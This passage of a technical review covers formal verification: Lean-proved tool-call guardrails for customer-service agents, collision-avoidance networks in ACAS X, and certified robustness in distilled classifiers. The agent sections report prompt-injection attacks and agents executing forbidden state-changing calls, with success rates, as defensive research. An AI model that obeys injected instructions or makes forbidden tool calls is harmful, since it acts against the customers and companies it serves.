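The checks ruled out violations by construction, so the more interesting result is that task success did not fall. The gains for the car assistant and the medical records are statistically significant, but those on the 50 airline tasks could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call helps the agent because it learns from the error message which rule the call broke and can then try something else.

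Program code can contain mistakes too. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their rules in the proof assistant Lean and proved that the program applies them correctly. The program allows a tool call only if some rule permits the call, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and none of the necessary data is missing or malformed. Requirements can refer to the past, for example that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. The theorem states that, for every policy and every history of events, any call the program allows satisfies a separate mathematical definition of the policy. Lean checks the proof once, when engineers build the policy, so individual calls need no new proof.

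This protects the outside world only if every consequential call passes through the program and the program has correct information about the world. The program takes its facts from the database and a log, so a planted note claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect. But the proof does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a language model did this step and sometimes produced wrong records, so the system's safety again depended on a network being right.

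Sankar and colleagues tested five small and medium-sized Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks each. Without protection, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, they executed none. Two other guardrails, ToolSafe and Progent, did not significantly change the share of runs with such calls. A language model that graded the runs wrongly flagged 18 LeanGuard runs in which the agent had activated roaming for a customer whose line really was abroad.

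Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused a call, and to 70.9% when it also returned the broken rule and a hint. Only the first drop is statistically significant. This fits Hong and colleagues' explanation, but the difference between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance. Success on retail tasks fell by more than the average, dropping 7.9 percentage points even with hints.

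A second test suite contained prompt injections, malicious instructions that an attacker gives to the agent directly or hides in text that it reads. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But in this test the agents had permission only to read data, and their success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecommunications, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, that rate stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. So the protection doesn't always make agents worse at ordinary tasks, but elsewhere much of it came from forbidding all changes, which isn't an option for a company that needs its agent to book flights.

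### Where nobody can write the rule

Critics object that many tasks have no exact checker. No program can decide with certainty whether medical advice is sound or a reply is polite. Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirements that their checks could not enforce: rules about tone, bans on made-up information, instructions to follow steps in a certain order, and rules that need common sense. LeanGuard has the same limitation, because it examines the agent's tool calls but not its text. When the harm was in the text, attacks on customer-service and travel agents succeeded in 30.2% of runs with LeanGuard and 41.0% without protection.

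Hong and colleagues reply that engineers can often replace a vague rule with a precise one. An airline may want its agent to offer compensation only when a customer explicitly asks. Code can't recognise every such request, but it can block the compensation tool until the customer has typed the word "compensation". Some customers who deserve compensation won't get it, so the new rule trades false-safe errors for false-unsafe ones. When a task follows a fixed procedure, engineers can split the agent into stages that run in order. They can leave the remaining requirements to a learned judge, whose errors then affect fewer requirements.

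A related objection is that writing rules by hand takes too long. Hong and colleagues had 88 requirements for the medical agent and wrote checks for 23 of them, partly because others needed medical knowledge they did not have. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a language model translate the same 88 requirements into Cedar, a formal language for access rules. A program checked the result for syntax errors and contradictions, and another language model checked whether it matched the original text. (Whether such translations are correct is a separate problem.)

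The new rules covered more of the policy. When Mondl and colleagues replayed runs that had already passed the handwritten checks, the new rules blocked 42 of 49 runs in which a user had tried to manipulate the agent. But they also blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. In many of these runs, the agent had skipped a confirmation that the policy requires and could not go back and ask for it in a replay, so the rules may be less obstructive in practice. The researchers did not measure task success, but they warn that developers tend to switch off protection that gets in the way too often. Cedar also evaluates each request independently of earlier ones, so rules about the order of actions need additional software.

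The approach works best for agents with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 test suites for agent safety and security, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated general rules that a program could check. An agent that can run any command on a computer is especially difficult, because a checker would have to predict what each command will do. LeanGuard stays safe by blocking any call whose effect it can't determine, but almost half of the 5,792 calls it blocked for this reason were general shell commands, the tool that such an agent needs most.

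## Whether rare errors matter once the network is in control: the aircraft collision-avoidance case

When a network steers a vehicle, each of its outputs affects its next input. A later output may correct an error within a second, or the error may lead to others and end in an accident. Researchers have studied this most closely in ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent mid-air collisions. ACAS Xa advises the pilots of crewed aircraft to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Both are designed to prevent *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Verification studies count these as collisions.

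### From a table of scores to 45 networks

ACAS Xu looks up its turn advisories in a table. The table covers 120 million encounters, each described by the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each encounter, the table holds a score for each of five options: no advisory ("clear of conflict"), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the option with the highest score.

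Designers compute such scores by dynamic programming. The score $Q(s,a)$ of advisory $a$ in state $s$ satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards slightly less weight. A collision carries a large penalty and an advisory a small one, because needless advisories disrupt the flight. If a collision cost 1,000 points and an advisory cost 1, the system would stay silent whenever a turn lowered the risk of collision by less than one in a thousand. The table therefore minimises an expected cost and does not try to rule out every collision.

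The full table takes hundreds of gigabytes. Even thinned out by a factor of 180, it takes over 2 GB, while older aircraft computers have room for about 120 MB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce the thinned-out table in about a thousandth of the space.

They first had to change the loss function. Suppose the table gives a left turn a score of −1.00 and no turn −1.10. A network that outputs −1.06 and −1.04 is off by only 0.06 on each, but it now prefers no turn. With the same errors in the opposite directions, it outputs −0.94 and −1.16 and still prefers the left turn. Squared error treats these two cases alike. The researchers therefore used an asymmetric loss, which for an error $e$ has the form

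$$\ell=\begin{cases}e^2 & \text{if the error favours the table's choice,}\\ k\,e^2 & \text{if a rejected advisory scores too high,}\\ 4k\,e^2 & \text{if the chosen advisory scores too low,}\end{cases}$$

with $k$ greater than 1. The factor of 4 makes up for the four rejected advisories in every state. With ordinary squared error, the network kept 72–74% of the table's turn advisories, and with the asymmetric loss it kept 90–94%.

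A single large network was accurate but took 50 times as long as looking up the table. Julian and colleagues therefore split the data by the nine values of time until loss of vertical separation and the five possible previous advisories, and trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one network has to run for each state, so the system was slightly faster than the table.

### As good as the table in simulation

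The first set of 45 networks had 25% more collisions than the table in simulated encounters, and Julian and colleagues found two causes. First, the table contains a penalty with sharp edges, which small networks blur, and trying to fit these edges also made the networks' other scores less accurate. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary program code to add it back to the networks' output. The second cause was a side effect of the asymmetric loss. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores in flight, for example so that it does not end a strong turn too early. The loss had widened the gap between the best and second-best scores so much that these adjustments often did not change the choice. The researchers solved this by training the networks to favour the choice that the table makes after the adjustments.

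They then simulated 10 million encounters with varied flight paths and sensor noise.

| Measure | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Encounters with an advisory | 67.1% | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Encounters with a reversed advisory | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Encounters with an interrupted advisory | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

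The final networks did better than the table on every measure except reversals. Their lead in collisions was only about 21 in 10 million encounters, so the safer conclusion is that they matched the table. This is still good evidence that accuracy is enough. The earlier large network disagreed with the table at 2% of its grid points but had 18% fewer collisions. The table treats every state like the nearest grid point, while a network's scores change smoothly between grid points, and in some encounters this led to an earlier or better turn. A network that deviates from an imperfect label source is not always less safe.

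Julian and colleagues wrote that even millions of simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and they suggested formal verification as the next step.

### Checking one decision at a time

The 45 networks soon became a standard test for network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still includes them, with ten properties and 186 checks. One property requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Each check covers a single decision, so a network could pass them all and still lead to a collision.

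In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) used a stricter check. An advisory passes if the aircraft, after following it for one second, can still avoid the intruder with the strongest climb or descent then available. If the network always chooses such an advisory when one exists, an encounter that starts out avoidable stays avoidable. They tested nine networks for VerticalCAS, their simplified system resembling an early ACAS Xa. They divided the dangerous states into 42,032 regions, and the verifier Reluplex found a counterexample in 3,957 of them, about 9%.

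In two thirds of these cases, the network gave no advisory although one was necessary. Some are plain mistakes, because a collision was imminent. Many others lie on the border between "climb" and "descend", where the test is too strict for any network to pass. At some points there, climbing is safe only on one side and descending only on the other, so the network would have to switch at exactly that point. The test also assumes the worst about the intruder's horizontal speed, which the network does not receive as an input. The 9% therefore overstates how often the networks are dangerous. It is also the share of regions with at least one bad state, not the share of states.

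### Following every encounter forwards

Finding out whether questionable decisions lead to collisions requires following complete encounters. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a verifier to find which advisories the network could give in each cell. Their method assumes that any of these advisories may occur anywhere in the cell, and marks every cell that the aircraft could reach one second later. It starts from the edge of the sensors' range and repeats this step until it marks a collision or finds no new cells. If it finds no new cells and has not marked a collision, the system is safe for all time, because the method covers every possible encounter and perhaps some impossible ones.

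For VerticalCAS, the verifier answered 52.5 million queries in 5.5 processor hours. With an intruder in level flight and a pilot who reacts immediately, the aircraft were always at least 390 ft apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the prescribed value by up to 5 ft/s². It failed when the pilot could react up to three seconds late. The network would repeatedly advise a descent and then reverse the advisory because the aircraft was still climbing on the previous one. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against a second reversal, and the proof succeeded.

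They also tested HorizontalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu, with the aircraft flying at a fixed 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. The tests took 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor hours. The first networks were safe only if the intruder flew perfectly straight and the aircraft turned at exactly the prescribed rate. The researchers then recomputed the table with a lower penalty for advisories and trained new networks on it. These networks remained safe with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but gave more advisories. The researchers could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5%, and their first attempts with an intruder as fast as the aircraft also failed.

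These proofs apply to two simplified systems, and HorizontalCAS improved because its table was changed, not because the networks became more accurate. The VerticalCAS networks agreed with their table only 94.9% of the time and were still proven never to cause a collision, presumably because a different advisory often keeps the aircraft apart too, or because the next one comes in time.

### Working backwards from a collision

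Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the ACAS Xu networks themselves, at all the speeds the networks were trained for. They made the task as easy as possible for the system by assuming that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly.

The method rounds positions, speeds and headings before they reach the networks, for example to multiples of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. All states in one box of this grid lead to the same advisory, so running the network once gives the advisory for the whole box. This removes the need to analyse the network's interior, and the network's size hardly matters.

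The search starts from the collisions. Bak and Tran covered every possible collision with boxes, for 4 positions, 11 speeds of the aircraft, 12 speeds of the intruder, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories, and level or vertically closing flight. That makes

$$4\times 11\times 12\times 240\times 5\times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

cases, and a computer can check each of them separately.

Suppose the last advisory before a collision was a weak right turn. The algorithm undoes one second of that turn to get the exact set of states the aircraft could have come from. It then runs the networks on each rounded state in this set and drops any state where they would not have advised a weak right turn, since that state cannot have led to this collision. It goes back another second from the states that remain. If none remain, this collision cannot happen in the rounded system. If the aircraft are more than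 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart in a remaining state, the distance at which ACAS Xu becomes active, the algorithm has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

The rounding might have caused that collision, so the researchers replay the encounter from the same starting state with the original networks and without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, they halve the rounding steps and search again. They proved that this procedure eventually finds a real collision or proves the rounded system safe.

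It usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was flying at 114 ft/s and an intruder approached from behind at 1,100 ft/s. Based on their starting positions, they would have missed each other by more than 4,000 ft if both had continued straight ahead. The network gave 54 right-turn advisories in a row, one per second, and turned the aircraft almost 90 degrees into the intruder's path. At the end they were 254 ft apart.

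An error rate per decision is of little use in judging such a case, because the network itself steered the aircraft along a path on which it kept giving bad advice. No single second of turning would have caused the collision, and a different advisory at almost any point before the last few seconds might have prevented it.

An intruder speed of 1,100 ft/s, or about 650 knots, is faster than an airliner normally flies, and few slow drones will ever meet such an intruder. But this speed was within the range for which the designers had trained the networks, and another collision involved ordinary speeds of 66 and 231 knots. In that encounter, the advisory changed from a weak left to a strong right turn just as the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These two numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think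 this jump probably caused the collision.

### What 300 million simulations missed

Bak and Tran also looked for collisions by random simulation under the same ideal conditions. They drew starting states uniformly from the whole operating range and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for level flight and another 100 for aircraft closing vertically.

| | Level flight | Closing vertically |
|---|---|---|
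| Collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own speed in a simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest own speed in a collision found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

In level flight, this is about one collision in 88,000 encounters. With vertical closure it is one in 21 million, so a single batch of 1.5 million would most likely contain none. Even with all 300 million simulations, the collisions wrongly suggested that an aircraft flying faster than about 450 ft/s is safe. The backward search found a collision at more than twice that speed.

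The simulations were right about the rate. A network that fails once in 88,000 encounters would pass the 13,809-sample test for a violation rate of 0.1% about 85% of the time, and it should pass, because its failure rate is below 0.1%. The rate does not predict how often accidents would happen, since real traffic is not spread evenly over all speeds and directions. The 2018 simulations had about 13 times as many collisions, but they included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, which could have caused them. Under Bak and Tran's assumptions, neither could cause a collision. Bak and Tran also point out that the usual safety measure, which compares the number of collisions with and without the system, can give a good result even if the system causes some collisions itself.

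The method can also prove safety. Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and halved the rounding steps for position and speed. They then proved that the rounded system had no collisions, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed for own speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and they found a real collision at 964 ft/s. They also repeated the HorizontalCAS test, keeping its fixed speeds but using the larger ACAS Xu networks, and proved the rounded system safe in about a minute.

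The proof for fast aircraft applies only to the networks with rounding, so engineers would have to build the rounding into the aircraft to benefit from it. The proof also checks for a collision only once per second. If two aircraft fly head-on toward each other, each at 1,200 ft/s, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 ft between checks, more than twice the width of the collision zone. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

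### Whether the table fails the same tests

These results don't prove that compression caused the collisions. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the ACAS Xu table they were derived from, and the table might have given the same advice. In one of their counterexamples, the network issued a turn advisory as soon as the intruder came within range, and the aircraft still collided. They suggest extending the system's range, which is the same for the networks and the table.

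The nearest available comparison concerns ACAS Xa. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the system's developers on run 13, a version of the actual table. They proved when each climb or descent advisory is safe if the intruder flies straight, and compared the result with the table at all 648.6 billion grid points. At 15.2 billion points (2.3%), the table's advice was not provably safe for a pilot who reacts after three seconds, even though another advisory was.

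Some of these advisories would create a collision. In one example, two aircraft were about to cross each other's altitude safely when the table advised one of them not to climb. That aircraft levelled off and collided with the other about 20 seconds later. The developers traced this to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table and began to improve them. Most of the 15.2 billion cases are less serious, because the test assumed that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, while the real system often corrects itself.

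Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore repeated the comparison in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* with a test that allows for a second advisory. (The 2019 study of the VerticalCAS networks adapted this test.) Depending on the assumptions about the pilot, between 32 million and 899 million points still failed, or 0.005% to 0.14% of the table. Not all of these points are dangerous, because the proved regions are somewhat too cautious. These percentages cannot be compared with the 9% for the networks, which counts whole regions and concerns a different system.

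So a table of this kind fails even without a neural network. Some of the ACAS Xu networks' failures probably come from their table too, but nobody can say how many until someone runs the same search on it. The search would work on the table, because it only needs to look up an advisory for each rounded state. The collision at the jump from −180 to 180 degrees looks more like the network's fault, because the table should have nearly the same scores for both angles.

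The table was never a verifier, so the networks had no guarantee to lose. Jeannin and colleagues proposed to add a guarantee, for example by checking each advisory at run time against the proved regions and replacing it if necessary. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, extended such regions to intruders that manoeuvre. They treat the encounter as a game and prove that the pilot has a winning strategy whatever the intruder does within set limits on its manoeuvres. The limits are necessary because no strategy can save an aircraft from a more agile one that is trying to hit it.

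### Certification since 2025

The 45 networks belong to an early prototype, so their collisions are not evidence about the ACAS X systems that aircraft may carry. Whether regulators will allow neural networks in such systems is still open. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance that asks for evidence of correct behaviour throughout a system's operating range, including rare cases. A new version was out for consultation in 2026. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have so far shown that some machine-learning systems can meet aviation's usual development standards only up to the middle of its five levels of criticality.

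Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose storing a list of the network's errors alongside it. They run the network on every grid point of the original table and save each point where it gives the wrong advisory, together with the right one. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Errors then take up memory but don't make the system less safe, so even a poor network would work with a longer list. The researchers could train on the entire table without worrying about overfitting, because the network is used only on grid points it was trained on.

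Christensen and colleagues built such systems for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. In the best designs, the networks were right at 97% or more of the grid points. The network and its list of errors together took up almost a thousandth of the table's space for HorizontalCAS and less than a tenth for VerticalCAS. HorizontalCAS had a higher proportion of errors, and they suspect that the same jump from −180 to 180 degrees was the cause. They suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead, which removes the jump.

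The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, which no test had shown for the network alone. Between grid points, the guarantee holds only if the system first rounds its measurements to the grid. The system also reproduces every mistake in the table, including any that would cause a collision. The state spaces of the full ACAS Xa and Xu are up to 10,000 times as large as those of the two simplified systems. Checking every point may still be feasible, since Jeannin and colleagues checked 648 billion points in about eight days on 480 processor cores. However, running a network at each point takes more computing than evaluating their formula.

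## Whether a certified teacher yields a certifiable student

The ACAS X networks learned from a table that nobody had proved safe. In image classification, the labels can come from another network, and that network sometimes has *certified robustness*. This is a proof that a classifier's answer stays the same under any change to its input up to a given size, called the *certified radius*. For images, the size is often the largest change to any pixel. A radius of 2/255 allows every pixel to become lighter or darker by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

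*Knowledge distillation* trains a student on the outputs of another network, the teacher. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for all classes, such as 80% cat, 15% dog and 5% fox. These contain more information than the label "cat". Engineers mostly use distillation to get a smaller network that is nearly as accurate.

### How much of the radius a student keeps

The teacher's margin $m$ at an image is its score for the answer it gives, minus the highest other score. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, it is still at least $m-Lr$ at distance $r$, so the certified radius is $m/L$. Now suppose that the student's margin for the same answer stays within $\delta$ of the teacher's over the whole neighbourhood. At distance $r$ it is at least

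$$m-\delta-Lr,$$

which is positive for every $r$ below $(m-\delta)/L$. With $m=1$ and $L=2$, the teacher's radius is 0.5. The student keeps 0.3 if $\delta=0.4$, and nothing if $\delta=1$.

Training measures $\delta$ only at samples. Suppose the student matches the teacher exactly at the image, where both have a margin of 1, but in some direction the student's margin falls by 20 per unit of distance while the teacher's falls by 2. The measured $\delta$ is zero, yet the student changes its answer at a distance of 0.05, a tenth of the teacher's radius. At a distance of 0.1, the teacher's margin is 0.8 and the student's is −1.

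Real networks behave similarly. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) distilled a teacher that resists attacks, using only unaltered photos from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The student classified 89.9% of the test images correctly, slightly more than the teacher's 88.7%. But under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with changes of up to 2/255, the teacher was still right on 72.4% of the images and the student on only 30.7%. With another teacher and changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 42.5% for the teacher and 0.5% for the student.

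### Matching the slopes as well

Ordinary distillation puts no limit on the student's slope between samples. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, therefore added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the teacher's and student's input gradients, which measure how the classification loss changes with each pixel. They also stated a theorem that a "perfect student" is robust up to at least the same radius as its teacher.

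A perfect student has a training loss of exactly zero on every example, so it matches the teacher's outputs $f_t(x)$ and, according to the proof, their slopes $g_t(x)$. The theorem also assumes that both networks are linear throughout the certified neighbourhood. For any permitted perturbation $\epsilon$, then,

$$f_s(x+\epsilon)=f_s(x)+\epsilon\cdot g_s(x)=f_t(x)+\epsilon\cdot g_t(x)=f_t(x+\epsilon).$$

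The student gives the same outputs as the teacher everywhere in the neighbourhood, so it is just as robust.

The middle step fails if the student is imperfect. If the margins differ by $e$ at the image and their slopes differ by $d$, the student's radius is only $(m-e)/(L+d)$. In the example above, $e=0.1$ and $d=1$ reduce the radius from 0.5 to 0.3, even if both networks are linear. Real networks are also nonlinear, which adds an error that comparing them only at the image can't detect.

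The assumption is also harder to satisfy than it looks. The training loss includes an ordinary classification term, which is zero only if the student gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1. At that probability, the loss gradient is zero regardless of the scores' slopes, so matching gradients no longer restricts those slopes.

Dropping that term from the assumption leaves a gap in the proof when there are more than two classes. For example, a teacher might give three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for every input. A student can match these probabilities at one image while its score for the second class rises by 100 per unit in some direction and its score for the third falls by 100. These two slopes cancel in the loss gradient, which is zero for both networks. But the student's answer changes at a distance of about 0.02 from the image. With two classes, equal loss gradients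 imply equal slopes of the margin, so the argument works.

In practice, matching gradients helps considerably but does not preserve all of the teacher's robustness. The table shows the share of images that the networks still classified correctly under attack.

| Network | CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | ImageNet, changes up to 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 56.7% | 59.4% |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 6.0% | 1.5% |
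| Student, with gradient matching | 17.8% | 37.5% |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos, gradient matching also lowered the student's accuracy on unaltered images from 66.3% to 54.2%. Combining gradient matching with training on attacked images raised the CIFAR-10 result to 27.5%.

Some of this robustness doesn't come from the teacher. One ImageNet teacher had never trained on attacked images and got every image wrong when AutoAttack could change pixels by up to 0.003. Its student still got 23.7% right under the same attack. Gradient matching apparently makes a student smoother even when the teacher isn't robust.

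Shao and colleagues also proved a bound that needs neither assumption. Within a given radius, the two networks' losses differ by at most the sum of their losses at the image, the radius times the difference between their gradients, and the amounts by which each network departs from a straight line. A loss below about 0.69 would guarantee a correct answer, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. For the student with gradient matching, the departure from a straight line alone was 4.9 at 8/255, so the bound is far too loose to certify this student. It does help explain why ordinary distillation, with a departure of 10.3, does worse. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023) later introduced an indirect way to match gradients, which improved other distillation methods in experiments.

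### Bounding the disagreement directly

Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, try to bound the margin calculation's $\delta$ over the whole neighbourhood. They call a student a faithful imitator around an image if, under every perturbation up to size $\epsilon$, each of the student's class probabilities is within $\delta$ of the teacher's. The student's margin can then be at most $2\delta$ smaller than the teacher's, since the leading class may lose $\delta$ while another gains $\delta$. If the teacher's margin is at least 0.5 throughout the neighbourhood and $\delta$ is 0.2, the student's is at least 0.1.

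The training method for such students searches for the perturbation at which teacher and student disagree most and trains the student to agree there. A similar search after training gives only a lower bound on the largest disagreement, so the guarantee comes from an upper bound, which a solver computes using linear bounds on both networks.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Guaranteed upper bound, ordinary distillation | Guaranteed upper bound, faithful distillation | Disagreement found by search, faithful distillation |
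|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.05 | 0.179 | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.248 | 0.061 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 0.671 | 0.474 | 0.187 |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.302 |

These are averages over test images. Faithful distillation clearly tightens the bounds, and for small changes to digits they are tight enough to be useful. A bound of 0.474 is too loose to be useful, because the teacher would need a lead of almost 0.95 throughout the neighbourhood. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound near 1 contains almost no information.

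Some of the looseness comes from the method, which bounds each network separately and compares the extremes. If a teacher's probability for "cat" ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 in the neighbourhood, even an identical copy gets a bound of at least 0.3, although the two networks' outputs never differ. Computing the bound also requires the range of the student's own outputs, which engineers could use to check directly whether the student's answer can change, without a certificate for the teacher. Comparing the networks is more useful when a later decision depends on the student's confidence and not just its answer.

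### A teacher with its own certificate

One certification method makes inheritance easier. *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to an image many times, runs a base network on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the correct answer has a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up a share $p_B$, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

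Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. The radius measures the overall change to the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With $\sigma=0.25$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32.

The vote averages over the noise, so strong disagreement at a few points hardly changes it. If the student differs from this teacher on 5% of the noisy copies, at least 85% of its votes are still correct and its radius is at least 0.26. Random sampling can measure the rate of disagreement with a stated confidence, but not the largest disagreement in a neighbourhood.

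Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, trained students to match a certified teacher's outputs on noisy CIFAR-10 images. They then smoothed each student and certified it by counting its own votes, without carrying over the teacher's certificate. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a certificate for the required radius. At a radius of 0.5, the teacher reached 57.4% and its three students between 58.3% and 59.4%. Networks of the same three designs, trained with the teacher's method, reached between 53.8% and 57.7%. Training students to match the teacher was about eight times faster on average.

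A certified teacher can produce a certifiable student, at least with smoothing. Using the teacher shortens training, but the student must still be certified separately.

### Teachers that resist attacks but have no certificate

Smoothing works best when the limit applies to the overall change. When the limit applies to each pixel, bound propagation gives the strongest certificates for standard ReLU networks, but some of the most useful teachers have almost no certificates. Engineers train these teachers on attacked images to make them *empirically robust*. Such networks resist known attacks well, but verifiers usually can't prove that no attack exists. Certified training produces networks that are easier to verify but less accurate on ordinary images. Two methods from 2026 use distillation to recover some of the lost accuracy.

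*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which uses the teacher's activations just before the last layer, computed on the unaltered image, as a target for the student. The student is trained to keep its own activations at that layer close to the target on an attacked image and, to an adjustable degree, across the bounds on those activations under all permitted changes. A separate part of the loss trains the student to classify correctly, using a similar mixture of attacks and bounds.

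The AD-CERT method from Melis and colleagues keeps the teacher away from the bounds:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}}.$$

The first term measures the difference between the teacher's probabilities on the unaltered image and the student's on an attacked one. The second is the worst classification loss that the student's own bounds allow, and it does not involve the teacher. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

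In both studies, the teacher and the student were seven-layer convolutional networks. The table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. CC-IBP is CC-Dist without the teacher, and MTL-IBP is closely related to AD-CERT but uses true labels instead of a teacher's probabilities. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 are reduced versions of ImageNet.

| Images and largest change per pixel | CC-Dist | CC-IBP (no teacher) | AD-CERT | MTL-IBP (no teacher) |
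|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | not tested | not tested | 99.25 / 98.53 | 99.18 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | not tested | not tested | 98.85 / 93.98 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
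| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 28.62 / 14.12 | 26.41 / 13.56 | not tested | not tested |

Distillation raised certified accuracy by at most about one percentage point. CC-Dist raised standard accuracy more, by 1 to 2.6 points. Its 0.16-point gain in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is within the variation between training runs.

The choice of network can matter more than the teacher. SortNet, whose outputs can never change faster than its inputs, reached a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without any teacher. The two distillation methods, AD-CERT and CC-Dist, are hard to rank. When Melis and colleagues trained both in the same set-up, AD-CERT led by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but CC-Dist did much worse in that set-up than in De Palma's own experiments. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

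Neither method passes certificates from teacher to student, because the teachers have hardly any. De Palma certified the teacher on 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at a perturbation radius of 2/255, and the student on 64.4%. Yet the teacher withstood AutoAttack on 73.3% of the whole test set, slightly more than the student's 70.7%. The teacher may well be robust on most of those 500 images, but the verifier could not prove it within the limit of ten minutes per image.

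Melis and colleagues list their teachers' certified accuracy as approximately zero because their verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to establish that figure. De Palma's larger test supports it for CIFAR-10, but the true figure for TinyImageNet might be higher, since De Palma's teacher reached 17.4% on that dataset.

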